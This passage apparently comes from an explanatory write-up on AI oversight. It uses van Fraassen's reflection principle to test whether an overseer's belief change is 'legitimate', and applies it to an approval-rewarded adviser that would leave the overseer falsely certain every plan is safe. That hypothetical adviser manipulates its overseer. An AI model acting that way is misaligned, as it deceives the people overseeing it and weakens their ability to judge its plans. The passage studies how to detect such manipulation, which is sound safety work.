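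The comment most relevant to the overseer develops the idea behind *Legitimate Deliberation*. It uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says that people should trust their own future opinions:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = x\big) = x.$$

If you learned that you would later give a claim a probability of 90%, you should give it 90% now. The principle has exceptions, such as when you expect to be drunk, forget something or be gaslit. The comment calls a way of changing one's mind *legitimate* if it respects the principle. Many people avoid heroin because they expect that taking it would make them want more, and they don't regard that change as legitimate.

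An overseer could apply this test before hearing any argument. Suppose they know that 80% of plans are safe and expect the approval-rewarded adviser to leave them certain that every plan is safe. The probability that a plan is safe, given that they end up certain it is, is then only 0.8. The principle requires 1, so they should not let this adviser persuade them. If they expect to become certain only about plans that really are safe, as with the truth-rewarded adviser, that probability is 1.

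Byrnes finds "legitimate" a more helpful word than "not manipulative", but doesn't think it is a True Name. According to the comment itself, what makes a change legitimate is probably as complex as human values. For questions of fact, the test is more precise than that suggests. The overseer doesn't have to follow the adviser's reasoning, but does have to predict correctly how the adviser will affect them. An overseer who mistook the approval-rewarded adviser for the truth-rewarded one would expect to become certain only about safe plans, and would let it persuade them.
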